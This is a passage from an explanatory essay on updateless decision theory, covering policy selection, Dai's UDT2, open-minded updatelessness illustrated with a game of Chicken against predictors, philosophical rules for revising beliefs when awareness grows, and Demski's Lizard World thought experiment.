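*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018), which grew out of a discussion with Demski, suggests a way to choose among such rows. The agent should first learn everything it can about facts that stay the same when Omega imagines the other outcome, and only then choose a policy.

In the essay's example, Omega pays $2 if a hidden bit is 1, provided the agent would have paid $1 had it been 0. Before playing, the agent may look at a second bit, which matches the hidden one three times in four. Suppose both values are equally likely. If the agent always pays, it expects

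½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50

If it looks, and adopts the policy of paying only when the second bit is 1, it expects

½ × (¾ × $2 − ¼ × $1) = $0.625

So looking is worth 12.5 cents, but only if Omega leaves the second bit unchanged when it imagines the hidden bit coming out differently. If Omega changes both, the agent does better by choosing its policy without looking.

By this rule, the agent facing the 100-digit number may keep the results in the third row. A number that is odd and not a multiple of 3 could be prime or composite, so Omega can keep both facts when it imagines the other case, but it can't keep a proof that the number is composite. The agent therefore pays. This is a better answer than "stop at a sensible time" because it depends on the agent's problem, not on how fast the inductor runs.

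The agent must know what Omega leaves unchanged, and with mathematics this may have no clear answer. Nesov imagined Omega replacing the result of the subroutine in the agent's program that computes the digit. A commenter asked what would happen if the outcome depended instead on whether 0 is even. Nesov thought the same operation was possible in principle but much harder, because so much else in the agent's mind depends on that fact.

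*Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that even a digit of pi is too entangled with the rest of mathematics to replace cleanly. An inductor contains traders who calculate pi by many methods, some heavily disguised. Suppose the true digit earns the reward, and Omega imagines the other digit by altering every calculation of pi that it can recognise. An inductor that relies on disguised calculations will notice the inconsistency and can tell that it is in Omega's imagined case. Paying there costs it no real money, so it pays and earns the reward. An inductor that relies on ordinary calculations notices nothing wrong, refuses to pay, and earns nothing. Their rewards differ because of how they do arithmetic, and the essay concludes that this kind of mugging is unfair. It also concludes that such problems have more to do with controlling what the predictor computes than with caring about impossible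 worlds.

### Letting the agent decide when to stop thinking

Wei Dai had suggested some years earlier that the agent could choose its own stopping time. He described the idea, updateless decision theory 2, on a mailing list in January 2011 and later reposted it in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. He changed his earlier theory so that the agent chooses a program to turn itself into, instead of a table of responses, and counts the time it spends choosing as one of the consequences of its choice.

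One of Dai's variants of Newcomb's problem shows why the timing of a decision matters. Omega simulates the agent for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and fills the closed box only if the simulation has decided by then to take only that box. The agent can compute for 10²⁰⁰ steps without penalty. If it uses them all, it finds the closed box empty even if it decides to take only that one, because the simulation stopped before reaching that decision.

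Under the new theory, the agent regularly interrupts its reasoning to compare the programs it could become, including one that keeps thinking and repeats the comparison later. In the Newcomb variant, it can see that thinking past 10¹⁰⁰ steps would lose it the million, so it decides to take one box before then. According to the reposted version, Dai is no longer very happy with the theory. When Christiano asked how policy selection differed from it, Demski replied that he could define his own proposal precisely, and that *f* determines how updateless the agent is.

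Dai's agent doesn't need anyone to choose *f*, but it has to use its own beliefs to judge whether they are good enough. Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, points out that the early beliefs would at least have to include an accurate estimate of how poor they are. Logical inductors don't guarantee this, so an inductor at stage 14 might be quite confident that it has thought enough when it hasn't.

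*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* combines Dai's idea with a prior over mathematical theories, some of which may be inconsistent. The agent might give equal weight to a theory in which the billionth digit of pi is even and one in which it is odd. It uses this prior to choose which program to run, so it pays in the mugging but computes the digit for an ordinary bet. According to the notes, this works "given a suitable prior", so someone still has to decide which mathematical facts the prior treats as uncertain.

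### Instructions for a cleverer self

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that agents built on logical inductors can prefer to be committed to a different choice. Garrabrant notes that updateless decision theory would fix this in an ordinary probabilistic setting.

Garrabrant argues that the cure works in the standard models because the later self is no cleverer than the earlier one. The agent in these models is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every consequence of what it knows, so it learns only by observing. The earliest self can therefore write a table listing what to do after each observation, and all the later selves can follow it without thinking.

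An agent that also learns mathematics becomes more capable over time. Its earliest self can't write a table covering every theorem it might later prove, since even twenty yes-or-no questions would need more than a million rows. Instead, it has to choose a complicated program and hand over control without understanding what the program will do. Garrabrant therefore groups this with other problems in which a weaker agent must get a stronger one to do what it wants, as people must if they build an AI more capable than themselves.

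Policy selection avoids the worst of this because the policies that do well in Demski's examples tend to be simple. "Pay if the later price of 'even' is above 50 cents" depends on a single number, and the early state can understand it. But the agent can't benefit if its later self thinks of a better policy. If the early state chooses "do whatever the later self thinks best", it gives control back to an agent that refuses Omega. Demski admits that the policy is locked in and says he would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use. In *Predictable Exploration*, a forerunner of the proposal, he considered a longer chain of stages in which each decides how the next will decide, and was left asking "what's the earliest stage which we are OK giving power?"

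More recent work has made progress in cases where Garrabrant's difficulty doesn't arise. *Understanding Trust* (2025) studies which properties of an agent persist when the agent can modify itself. As *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* explains, a theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport shows that an updateless agent never strictly prefers to change its own design. But the theorem assumes a coherent prior and logical omniscience, so it covers only agents that never learn anything by thinking.

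### Two agents behind two veils

Going back to an early stage creates another problem when two agents do it at once. In some moral theories, people agree on rules from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which position in society they will occupy. Demski compares an updateless agent to someone who steps behind a veil to coordinate with other versions of itself. This makes sense for one agent, because all its versions share a prior. But two agents may choose different veils, and neither can check whether they match without looking out from behind its own.

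In Chicken, an updateless agent has the advantage over an opponent that updates, because it commits first. Two updateless agents end up in a commitment race, which Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Each wants to commit first, but also wants to know how the other will respond before it settles its policy.

Trying to decide at a higher level than the opponent also means comparing many more options in less time. A driver in Chicken has two moves. There are four rules for responding to the other driver's move, 16 for responding to the other driver's choice among those four, and 65,536 for responding to a choice among those 16. The driver must also decide in a way simple enough for the opponent to predict.

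K and N, the two AIs with the fuel, would fight again if each went back to a stage where it took its own standard of fairness for granted. Going back further wouldn't help, because they would lose even more of what they might have learned about each other.

Demski argues that people can often assume others share their prior because everyone has spent a long time learning about much the same reality. Once they all set aside what they have learned, they have no reason to expect their priors to match. He thinks agents usually need to learn before they can settle on compatible policies, even if only by imagining how repeated games would go. He still favours being updateless about observations, but says it doesn't seem to make sense for logical facts. This makes him uncomfortable because he doubts that the two can be cleanly separated.

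Demski tentatively suggests that agents might learn to be updateless. An agent would use its experience to build a veil that accurately reflects the possibilities, then choose its policy from behind it. If both agents did this carefully, their veils would be more likely to match. K and N, for example, might both have learned to allow for two standards of fairness. Demski says it is unclear whether this would help agents coordinate, and that they may need something further from updateless decision theory.

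Veils built from experience match only if the experiences are similar enough. Alice and the other driver on her roads both counted their dares correctly, but their records differed because only Alice had ever given way. If each built a veil from their own uncorrected record, one would commit to giving way and the other to standing firm.

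## Keeping new ideas while setting evidence aside

An agent that goes back to an earlier stage of observation or reasoning also goes back to a time when it had fewer ideas. N's prior, for example, had no estimate to correct for the chance of meeting an honest agent with a different standard of fairness, because N had never thought of such an agent.

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose that when an agent first conceives of a possibility, it should ask what probability it ought to have given that possibility at the outset. The agent imagines that its earlier self had the new idea but not the observation that prompted it. It then follows the policy that would have been best under this corrected prior.

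N would therefore tell its earlier self that some agents use the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard, but not mention K's demand. The earlier self can then consider tolerating either standard, which would let N settle with K without giving in to greedier demands. N may still fight, because if it concludes that it should have expected only one agent in ten to insist on the other standard, it may find that insisting on its own was the better policy.

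### Open and closed minds

An agent is closed-minded, in the authors' sense, if it keeps to its plan whatever it later thinks of. Such an agent never goes back on itself, but it is stuck with any gap in its original list of possibilities. Sometimes its plan doesn't even tell it what to do. A player who has planned a move and then discovers a rule forbidding it has no plan for that turn. (The authors suggest that the player could follow the closest plan that the rules permit, or be open-minded in such cases only.)

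The open-minded agent revises its prior, which is different from updating. Updating moves probability among possibilities already on the agent's list. If the agent was certain that one of two things was true, updating can't give any probability to a third. The open-minded agent makes a longer list and assigns a new prior to everything on it, as though it had started with that list. It then picks the best policy consistent with its past actions, which it can't undo.

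Macé, Clifton and Kollin mainly have in mind AI systems in a commitment race. A system that hurries to become updateless has little time to think of everything that matters. If it is also closed-minded, it cannot later correct for what it left out.

### A predictor Alice had not imagined

The authors illustrate the proposal with the same game of Chicken as before, except that Alice starts out knowing only about normal predictors. She is certain that a predictor who foresees her driving on will swerve, so she plans to drive on whatever happens. Then the predictor dares. The authors assume that this makes her think of the crazy type for the first time. (They mention that it could give her other ideas, for instance that the predictor really swerved and her senses deceived her.)

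Alice's situation now depends on what she has thought of as well as on what she has seen, which gives three possible histories:

- she sees the predictor swerve and knows only of the normal type;
- she sees the predictor dare and still knows only of the normal type;
- she sees the predictor dare and has now thought of the crazy type.

The second history never occurs, because a dare always gives her the idea. The model includes it because Alice pictures it beforehand when she imagines a dare.

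A policy specifies what Alice does in each history, with *d* for dare and *s* for swerve. The closed-minded Alice follows *ddd*. The open-minded Alice, once she has the idea, compares *ddd* with *dds*, which has her swerve in the third history. If *p* is the probability she now thinks she should have given to the crazy type, *ddd* is worth −10*p* and *dds* is worth −1, as if she had known about both types all along, so she swerves if *p* is above one in ten.

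The paper suggests two ways she might arrive at *p*. If she divides her probability equally between the types she can think of, *p* is one half. Driving on then has an expected loss of 5, so she swerves. The paper calls this unrealistic. More plausibly, she would ask what kinds of evolutionary process shape the reasoning of the opponents she might meet, and how often such processes produce drivers who never turn. If she then estimates *p* at 5 per cent, she drives on.

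At 5 per cent, the open-minded Alice leaves the dare out of her calculation and crashes, whereas an updating Alice would take the dare as proof that the predictor is crazy and would swerve. The open-minded Alice therefore still has some power to resist threats, including kinds she had never imagined.

### Daring her in order to give her the idea

Now suppose she puts *p* at one half. A normal predictor can foresee that she will follow *dds*. If it swerves, she never thinks of crazy predictors and drives straight. If it dares, she thinks of them, decides that she should have allowed for them, and swerves. So the predictor dares, and the dare only has to make her think of crazy predictors. It doesn't have to convince her that this predictor is crazy, because she ignores the dare as evidence.

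The authors call an agent exploitable in this sense if some opponent's best policy gives the agent a new idea, and the policy the agent then prefers does worse against that opponent than its old policy would have done. Alice is exploitable by a normal predictor, which does best by daring. Against it, *dds* gets her −1, while *ddd* would have got her 0.

They therefore define two versions of open-mindedness. The first kind of agent always follows the policy that is best ex ante by its revised prior. The second kind does too, unless this would make it exploitable, in which case it returns to the policies it found acceptable before it had the idea. For Alice, the second version means choosing *ddd*, which at even odds has an expected loss of 5 instead of 1. The two versions agree when *p* is below one in ten. Above that, no policy in this game is both best ex ante and safe from exploitation.

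The authors prefer the first version because they care more about choosing the best policy ex ante than about avoiding exploitation. They take the same view of any Alice who gives way on the basis of an accurate prior. In later discussion, a defender of the proposal compared her with an Alice who had known about crazy predictors from the start. That Alice would also have given way at these odds, and normal predictors would have exploited her. So an opponent who gives Alice the idea leaves her no worse off than if she had been fully aware. The defender concluded that open-minded agents give others a reason to tell them only things they would have wanted to know.

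The second version also treats agents with identical beliefs differently. Suppose one Alice thinks of crazy predictors on her own the day before the game, another thinks of them only when she sees the dare, and both settle on the same prior. The first may swerve, because no opponent gains by giving her an idea she already has, but the second has to drive on. Yet a normal predictor takes the same 1 point from either Alice if she swerves, and it is hard to see why the second should risk a crash because of where she got the idea.

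### Telling her only half of it

Kokotajlo was not persuaded. He asked why exploitation through new ideas was any less objectionable than the ordinary kind, in which someone learns that you give in to threats and therefore threatens you. He imagined an opponent telling an open-minded agent that, although the agent would not update on the threat, its awareness would grow and so it would give in anyway. If agents revise their priors whenever somebody surprises them, each has a reason to commit to a strategy nobody else has thought of and hope the others adapt, which looks very much like another commitment race.

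He allowed that a reconstructed prior may be harder to influence than ordinary beliefs. An opponent who does something Alice has already considered teaches her nothing new, so dares after the first don't raise *p*. But he wanted someone to show how much of the problem this solves, and doubted that it solves all of it.

The defender's claim about incentives is also doubtful when Alice could have more than one new idea. Suppose that 20 per cent of predictors are crazy and another 15 per cent are vindictive. A vindictive predictor swerves for a firm driver, but if it foresees that she would give way, it runs her off the road, which is as bad for her as a crash. Alice knows of neither type at first. Until she thinks of a type, she assumes that predictors of that type are normal, and as soon as she thinks of it, she gives it its correct probability.

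| What Alice has thought of | Standing firm | Giving way |
|---|---|---|
| Normal predictors only | 0 | −1 |
| Normal and crazy | −2 | −1 |
| Normal, crazy and vindictive | −2 | −2.35 |

If she knew about all three types of predictor, she would stand firm. But a normal predictor has no wish to bring the vindictive type to her attention, and its dare makes her think only of the crazy type. She gives the crazy type exactly the right probability, but she still gives way because she mistakes vindictive predictors for normal ones. She would have wanted to know about crazy predictors only if she could also have learned about vindictive ones.

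In this example the unexploitable version gets the right answer, but partly by luck. Without the vindictive type, the same rule would have led her into needless crashes. Still, an opponent will choose to give her ideas that suit it, which is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of any idea that arrives with a threat.

The authors give three possible reasons why an open-minded agent might want to close its mind. Open-mindedness may take more computation. The agent may expect open-mindedness to lead to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse. Others may also respond differently to a closed-minded agent, for instance because they can simulate a fixed policy more easily and so find the commitment more credible. This last reason is much like the reason for throwing out the steering wheel, so an agent may have the strongest incentive to close its mind in the very situations where missing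 an idea would be dangerous.

### Which changes count as new ideas

An agent following the proposal has to know which of its changes of mind come from new ideas. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom the authors thank for comments, later posted examples, several of them written by Lukas Finnveden. Someone who realises for the first time that they might be living in a computer simulation becomes aware of a new way the world could be. If they had already thought of this and then realise that a certain argument makes it likely, they have only worked out a consequence.

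Many cases involve both a new idea and a change in probability. Most people who learn Newtonian physics have never thought of the law that force equals mass times acceleration, so the law is a new idea to them. But some had already pictured an object gliding forever in empty space and thought it unlikely, so part of what they learn is to change the probability they give it.

In another example, a forecaster estimates the chance that a government will fall by looking up how often governments fall. Later a natural disaster brings this one down. The forecaster had never thought of disasters as a cause, but some of the past falls involved them, so the estimate already included that risk. Alice could be in a similar position. If she had known that firm drivers crash in 4 per cent of games and had never asked why, she would already have expected to lose 0.4 by standing firm. The idea of a crazy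 predictor would explain the crashes without changing her policy. DiGiovanni grants that it is often unclear how far people have allowed for things they have not thought of.

Even when the idea is clearly new, Alice has to give it a probability. Kokotajlo thought reconstructing a prior this way "seems fishy", because it assumes that an agent can set aside its empirical evidence and keep what it has learned by reasoning. The proposal's defender partly agreed, since an agent may think of a mathematical statement and see a proof of it at the same moment. The agent would then have to act on the credence it would have had with the idea but without the proof, and nobody knows how to set such credences. The defender replied that every decision theory with a prior over logical facts has this problem.

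But Alice has trouble even without any mathematics. She learned everything she knows about evolution and the minds of other drivers by observation. If she discards all of it, she is left with little except general principles, such as dividing her probability equally, and she swerves. If she discards only the dare, she may arrive at 5 per cent and drive on. Under the proposal, she clearly keeps the idea and discards the dare. It is less clear what happens to the rest of her knowledge, because the proposal assumes a theory for setting priors without supplying one. Demski tries to narrow this gap in a later extension.

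### What should happen to the old probabilities

Perhaps an agent could work out the new prior from the old one. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013, which they called reverse Bayesianism. When someone becomes aware of a new possibility, the old ones should keep their relative probabilities. In symbols, if P gives the probabilities before and P⁺ those after,

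P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

for old possibilities A and B. If Alice had thought her opponent 60 per cent likely to be a local and 40 per cent likely to be a visitor, and now gives 20 per cent to something entirely new, locals and visitors drop to 48 and 32. The ratio is still three to two.

The rule does not specify how much probability the new possibility should get. If it got 5 per cent, locals and visitors would have 57 and 38, again a ratio of three to two. Alice's decision depends entirely on how much the new possibility gets, so she could not use the rule to decide whether to swerve even if it were correct.

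The rule that existing probabilities must keep their ratios when you think of a new possibility is probably not correct in general. Anna Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, asks us to imagine staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be either man. You therefore give probability one half to the singer being Bob, and also one half to the singer being a tenant, since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. Under the rule, "Bob" and "a tenant" must stay equally probable, so you must give no probability to the singer being the other tenant, even though you now think there might be one.

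We might save the rule by applying it only to some pairs of possibilities, but the pairs that seem right can differ between cases of the same form. In the flat case, it seems natural to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely and to let "a tenant" become more likely than "the landlord". Mahtani compares this with the toss of a fair ten-pence coin. You think that the tails side always shows a lion, and then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Here heads and tails should stay equally likely, and some of the lion's probability should move to Stonehenge. If you treated the coin like the flat, you would conclude that a fair coin is more likely to land tails because tails can have two different pictures.

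Since the cases have the same structure but need different answers, no formal rule about the old probabilities can get both right. Mahtani's explanation is that people have attitudes towards things they have never consciously considered. You will be astonished to hear of another tenant if you have stayed in Bob's small flat many times, but hardly surprised if this is your first visit and the place looks like shared accommodation. You had not thought of the other tenant in either case, but your different reactions show that you already had different attitudes to the possibility.

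This gives Alice a way to estimate *p* without relying on the dare. She can ask how surprised she would have been if a friend had told her, a week before the game, that some drivers never turn. But if she already had an attitude toward that possibility, an updateless Alice might have used it in her original plan, which makes it harder to distinguish an open mind from a closed one. Mahtani accepts that in many supposed cases of awareness growth, the person may have had a credence in the new possibility from the start.

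### When an idea changes what old evidence means

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, object to reverse Bayesianism for a different reason. In one of their examples, your partner claims to be working late, but you see her go into your best friend's house. You become convinced that the two are having an affair rather than just a warm friendship. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You have seen nothing new, but an affair now seems less likely, relative to a warm friendship, than it did before.

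In that case the new idea adds something to the list, but an idea can also divide up what is already there. Suppose you are wondering whether tonight's foreign film will be a thriller or a comedy, and it occurs to you that its language could be easy or difficult. You know the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, which you associate with thrillers. You therefore become more confident that the film is a thriller, again without any new observation.

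A defender of the rule could split each case into two steps. First the idea arrives and leaves the old ratios alone, and then some further learning changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because the second step would be a spontaneous change with nothing to justify it. They also consider a weaker rule,

P⁺(A | T*) = P(A)

where T* stands roughly for everything the agent used to think possible. It requires the old probabilities to hold only on the assumption that the truth lies among the old possibilities. This fails for the film, since every film on the longer list was already on the shorter one in a less detailed form, and the rule would forbid any change. They leave open whether it holds when an idea adds something wholly new. In their view, a new idea can alter how the agent understands all its old ones, so there is no clean boundary between the beliefs it affects and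 those it doesn't.

The open-minded agent can handle these examples because it writes a new prior and doesn't have to preserve the old ratios. It can give surprise parties some weight in that prior, then ask what it should have planned to do on seeing a partner at a friend's door. But it can no longer defend the new prior by pointing to how little it differs from the old one.

### How much freedom this leaves

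The usual arguments for updating don't supply the missing constraint either. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, takes six of them and asks what each implies about new ideas. All six support the standard rule for new evidence, but they disagree about awareness growth:

- two place no constraint on the new beliefs;
- two require only that the old probabilities be a weighted average of the ones the agent might end up with;
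- two require the agent to keep its old probabilities when an idea divides up existing possibilities, but place no constraint on it when an idea adds something new.

The first two arguments fail here because they evaluate plans for revising beliefs. Someone can plan in advance how to respond if a coin lands heads, but can't plan how to respond to a specific new idea without already having it. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025), which studies procedures in which participants report their preferences in stages, notes a similar limit. A participant who isn't aware of everything cannot envision all the situations she might face, so she can't choose a complete strategy beforehand. Alice could not have chosen *dds* before the game because she could not have described the third history. The commitment she now carries out must therefore belong to a hypothetical earlier self who knew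 more than she did at the time.

The requirement about averages is less strict than it sounds, because an agent can justify almost any reaction by pointing to an equally odd reaction it would have had to something else. Suppose you think it 50 per cent likely that your friend Jan is on the left. You could jump to 99 per cent when you think of one distinction, provided that you would have dropped to 1 per cent if you had thought of another, since the average is still 50.

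Pettigrew thinks the last two arguments are too strict. Suppose you think Jan is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. If you know nothing about how common any of these views is, you might reasonably give each of the four a probability of a quarter. Your probability that Jan is a liberal then rises from a third to a half, which the two arguments would rule out.

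Pettigrew concludes that all these arguments bind an agent only while its prior keeps its authority, and that the prior can lose this authority when the agent becomes aware of a new possibility. This typically happens when the agent realises that if it had thought of the possibility at the beginning, it would have started with different probabilities and would now believe something else. The prior usually loses authority only over related beliefs. For example, after hearing about a new kind of liberal, you may rethink Jan's politics, but not your estimate of how many white rhinos are left.

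That comes close to the question an open-minded agent asks itself. Pettigrew also gives a reason not to be closed-minded. Suppose you are sure that Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and think each equally likely. For each view, you would pay £1 for a bet that returns £3 if Jan holds it. You break even if Jan holds one of these views, but lose £3 if Jan is a leftist. Once somebody mentions leftists, you can see that the three bets together could lose you money and can't make you any. A closed-minded agent sees this too, but still plans as though there were no leftists.

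But Pettigrew doesn't think rationality requires the agent to replace its prior in the way Macé, Clifton and Kollin describe, or to settle on any particular figure. (Philosophers who believe that a given body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences can avoid this result, because for them the old prior never mattered.) One Alice may reasonably decide that she should have given crazy predictors 5 per cent, and drive on, while another decides on 30 per cent and swerves. Since each chooses her figure with a car coming towards her, she has a strong motive to prefer a high one. If she gives in to that motive, she will swerve even though she has officially ignored the dare.

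### Leaving room for "something else"

A more traditional approach would limit this freedom. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson 2024) defends orthodox Bayesianism, which says that credences obey the laws of probability and change only by updating, and that the agent must be certain of whatever is necessarily true. Suppose someone gives you a wrapped book, and you can think of only two kinds, novels and poetry. Because it isn't a necessary truth that every book is one or the other, an orthodox agent must also give some credence, perhaps zero, to "something else", which philosophers call a catch-all. When you later think of short stories, you divide the catch-all into short stories and whatever is left. On this view, having a new idea always means drawing a distinction within something you already had in mind.

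Many Bayesians reject catch-alls because they see no principled way to assign a probability to what nobody has thought of. de Canson replies that assigning one is sometimes easy. If a present comes from a friend who loves experimental literature, "something else" may be the best guess. A physicist who knows how many successful theories have later failed may reasonably expect the true theory to be one that nobody has formulated yet. People also often have no idea how to choose between two options they fully understand. Steele and Stefánsson worry instead that, to make sense of "everything else", an agent would seem to need some grasp of the full set of possibilities, which it lacks.

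A catch-all could help Alice resist planted ideas. De Canson's account concerns which propositions she has in mind and doesn't settle what happens to their probabilities. Suppose she begins with 92 per cent for normal predictors and 8 per cent for "something else", and keeps these totals when she thinks of the crazy type. The crazy type can then get at most 8 per cent. Even if everything in the catch-all crashed into firm drivers, she would lose no more than 0.8 on average by standing firm. By swerving, she would lose at least 0.92 from the normal predictors alone. So as long as nothing is worse for her than a crash, no new idea about the other 8 per cent can make her swerve. If she began with 30 per cent in the catch-all, a single well-chosen dare might be enough to make her swerve.

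Alice gets this protection by being partly closed-minded. If 30 per cent of the predictors she meets are crazy and she keeps her original estimate of 8 per cent, she will crash into all the crazy ones. The open-minded proposal would let her decide that the catch-all should have been larger, but she would then have the same freedom and temptation as before. The proposal's defender agreed in the discussion that a catch-all can reduce the risk of bad commitments, but thought that Alice must still decide, once she has a specific idea, whether to judge her policy by the prior she had or the one she should have had.

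de Canson's argument also has an exception that matters here. Someone might be convinced that all books are novels or poetry, and so have no catch-all to divide. de Canson treats this as part of an older difficulty, that orthodox Bayesianism expects people to recognise every necessary truth and every logical relation. Alice, as Macé, Clifton and Kollin describe her, looks like such a person. She is certain that the predictor will swerve if she stands firm.

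Economists have begun to model agents who doubt that they have considered every possibility. According to *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a standard learning agent acts as if the truth must be among the models it is considering, even after surprises have repeatedly forced it to abandon earlier ones. The paper adds an agent who suspects that her list of models is incomplete but can't say what it leaves out. If Alice were like this, she could base her catch-all on how often she had been surprised. But that record would have the same flaw as her count of dares. If she tends to swerve when surprised, predictors have a reason to surprise her, and her record will make the unknown look more dangerous than it is.

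## Learning which starting beliefs to use

An open-minded agent corrects its prior when it thinks of something new. But a prior can also give an unreasonable weight to a possibility the agent has had in mind all along, and an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) will go on acting on that weight indefinitely. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) extends the open-minded proposal to this kind of mistake.

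### The same coin every week

Suppose Omega tosses its coin, the coin lands tails, and the agent pays $100. A week later Omega returns, explains that it is using the same toss, and asks for another $100. It will do this every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would also have come every week and paid the agent $10,000 for each week in which it predicted the agent would have paid on tails.

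Each payment is worth $4,950 according to the prior, as in the original game. (Demski assumes that a dollar always matters equally, and that later weeks count for somewhat less so that the totals stay finite.) An updateless agent that pays once has the same reason to pay every time, so it never stops. By the hundredth week it has paid $10,000 because of a coin whose result it has known for nearly two years.

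Demski suspects that many readers will start to feel foolish long before then. For those who don't, he suggests imagining that Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Some commenters were not persuaded. One would pay every week on the coin but never on the digit, and another saw little difference between the weekly mugging and a single visit in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Demski later accepted that the example persuades only people who already share his doubt, and he now relies more on a stranger example.

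### Lizard World

In the usual stories about Omega, the agent starts with a prior that fits its situation. A real agent would have to learn that the coin is fair and Omega is honest, which requires a broad prior that spreads probability over many possible worlds. Even after learning that it is facing Omega, an updateless agent will pay only if nothing else in that prior gives it a stronger reason to refuse.

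In Demski's Lizard World example, the inhabitants admire agents that update, and they richly reward anyone whose policy is to behave as an updating agent would, which includes refusing Omega on Earth. Let ε be the prior probability that the agent is in Lizard World instead of on Earth, and let the reward be worth *R* dollars.

Paying Omega: (1 − ε) × 4,950

Refusing: ε × *R*

Demski sets ε at one half, so the agent refuses if *R* is more than $4,950. If ε were one in a million, the reward would have to exceed about $4.95 billion, but a broad prior can include lizards that offer that much. Because the agent ranks policies by the prior, it refuses even if it has spent its whole life on Earth and is certain that it will never meet such a lizard.

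The rival predictor No-mega had a similar effect on the agent with the box, but that agent could at least apply what it learned to the next box. The lizards reward conduct on Earth at every date, so the agent's discovery that it lives on Earth never affects any of its decisions.

A commenter asked whether agents that update have the same problem. For example, someone convinced that God rewards people after death for never eating apples might avoid apples all their life. Demski agreed that they do but thought the problem was easier to fix in their case. Evidence can lower the agent's probability for such a God, and its designers can teach it more sensible estimates of what apples are worth. Neither remedy works for the lizards, because an updateless agent uses only their prior probability. A preference for simple hypotheses might not help either, because "the lizards reward updating everywhere"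 is a short description that covers Earth without mentioning it.

Another commenter objected that a broad prior would also contain anti-lizards, who punish what the lizards reward. The lizards can affect the agent's behavior only if they outweigh the anti-lizards. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case, but still thought it unlikely that everything would cancel out. He expected that imaginary worlds would often influence an agent more than what it knew about its own world, unless someone had designed its prior with this problem in mind.

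The cancelling would have to be quite exact. If lizards and anti-lizards both deal in sums of a million dollars, the agent refuses Omega once the lizards are half a percentage point more probable, because that difference is worth 5,000 dollars. With larger sums, a smaller difference is enough. But the objection does remove any reason to expect a consistent bias towards updating. The agent might refuse Omega because of one set of imaginary creatures and avoid apples because of another.

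Limited computing power might also keep the lizards from influencing an agent. One commenter suggested that an agent with little time to think would do better to spend it on more probable worlds, and Demski suspects that a limited agent can believe in only so many connections between worlds at once. These limits would reduce the problem only for agents that lack the computing power to think of it.

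### Two conditions on learning

Demski defines learning for an updateless agent in two ways. P₀ is the prior the agent starts with, and Pₙ is the prior it would have if it updated on its first *n* observations.

- **Learning-UDT:** for every *n*, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are best by Pₙ.
- **Eventual Learning:** at each time *t*, the agent acts as an updateless agent would with the prior P_f(*t*), where *f*(*t*) never decreases and grows without limit.

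Under Eventual Learning, the agent sets aside only its more recent observations, and every observation eventually enters the prior. The function *f* does for observations roughly what the early stage does for reasoning in policy selection. Suppose the agent makes one observation a week and learns in week 10 that Omega's coin landed tails. In week *t*, its prior includes the first *f*(*t*) observations, where *f*(*t*) is the square root of *t*, rounded down. The agent pays a total of $9,000 from week 10 through week 99. In week 100, the coin's result enters its prior and the agent stops paying.

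If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the same agent can keep paying. In week 100 it uses a prior that includes what it learned in its first ten weeks, perhaps including that Omega is honest, but not the result of the latest toss. Demski wants this result, so *f* has to grow slowly. With *f*(*t*) = *t*, the agent would satisfy the definition but refuse every mugging.

Learning-UDT is much harder to satisfy. In the weekly mugging, P₀ gives the coin even odds, so paying is always best by P₀. Once *n* is large enough to include the toss, refusing is always best by Pₙ. No agent can eventually do both, so Learning-UDT rules out this prior rather than specifying when an agent with it should stop paying. An agent could meet the condition here if its prior already gave tails a probability above about 0.9901, but then it would never have paid Omega.

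To satisfy Learning-UDT in general, an agent would need a prior under which its actions in one world have only limited effects on the others. Demski compares this to the common assumption in the study of learning that the environment contains no deadly traps. Researchers don't believe the assumption, but without it they can't show that exploring is ever wise. His imaginary critic objects that an agent with such a prior would be deluded if the world did contain weekly muggings, and Demski grants that it could.

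A different objection to Eventual Learning is that it gives the agent a motive to make itself permanently updateless, because in week 10 the agent would like to bind itself to keep paying after week 100. In 2024 Demski could reply that nobody had proved that updateless agents are any more content with their own design. He and two colleagues have since proved this in *Understanding Trust*, but only by assuming that an agent's rewards depend on what it does and not on how it decides. The same commentary on the 2024 essay gives a reason to doubt that assumption. A person programming a machine probably decides much as other people do, but a thousand years later the machine may decide much as other superintelligences do, so the two decisions can be linked to different events. Even if the assumption holds, the proofs don't fix a bad prior, because an updateless agent that obeys lizards is content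 to go on obeying them.

A more serious problem with Eventual Learning, at least for an agent like Alice, is that it may only delay giving in. Suppose a bully demands tribute every week, and the agent knows he is bound to carry out his threat. The agent can resist while it uses a prior from before it knew this. Once its prior includes this knowledge, resistance looks pointless and it pays, so a bully who could foresee when that would happen would only have to wait.

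In a December 2025 review of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy agreed that an agent can't be perfectly updateless and also learn. She thinks an agent should stick to its prior about physics but learn about logic. Such an agent would presumably keep paying forever in the coin problem but eventually stop paying in the digit-of-pi problem. She believed that a condition she had proposed for these agents implies something like Eventual Learning, but had not yet proved it. It is also unclear whether her division helps with Lizard World, since whether the lizards exist is a question about physics.

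### Which prior to build into a machine

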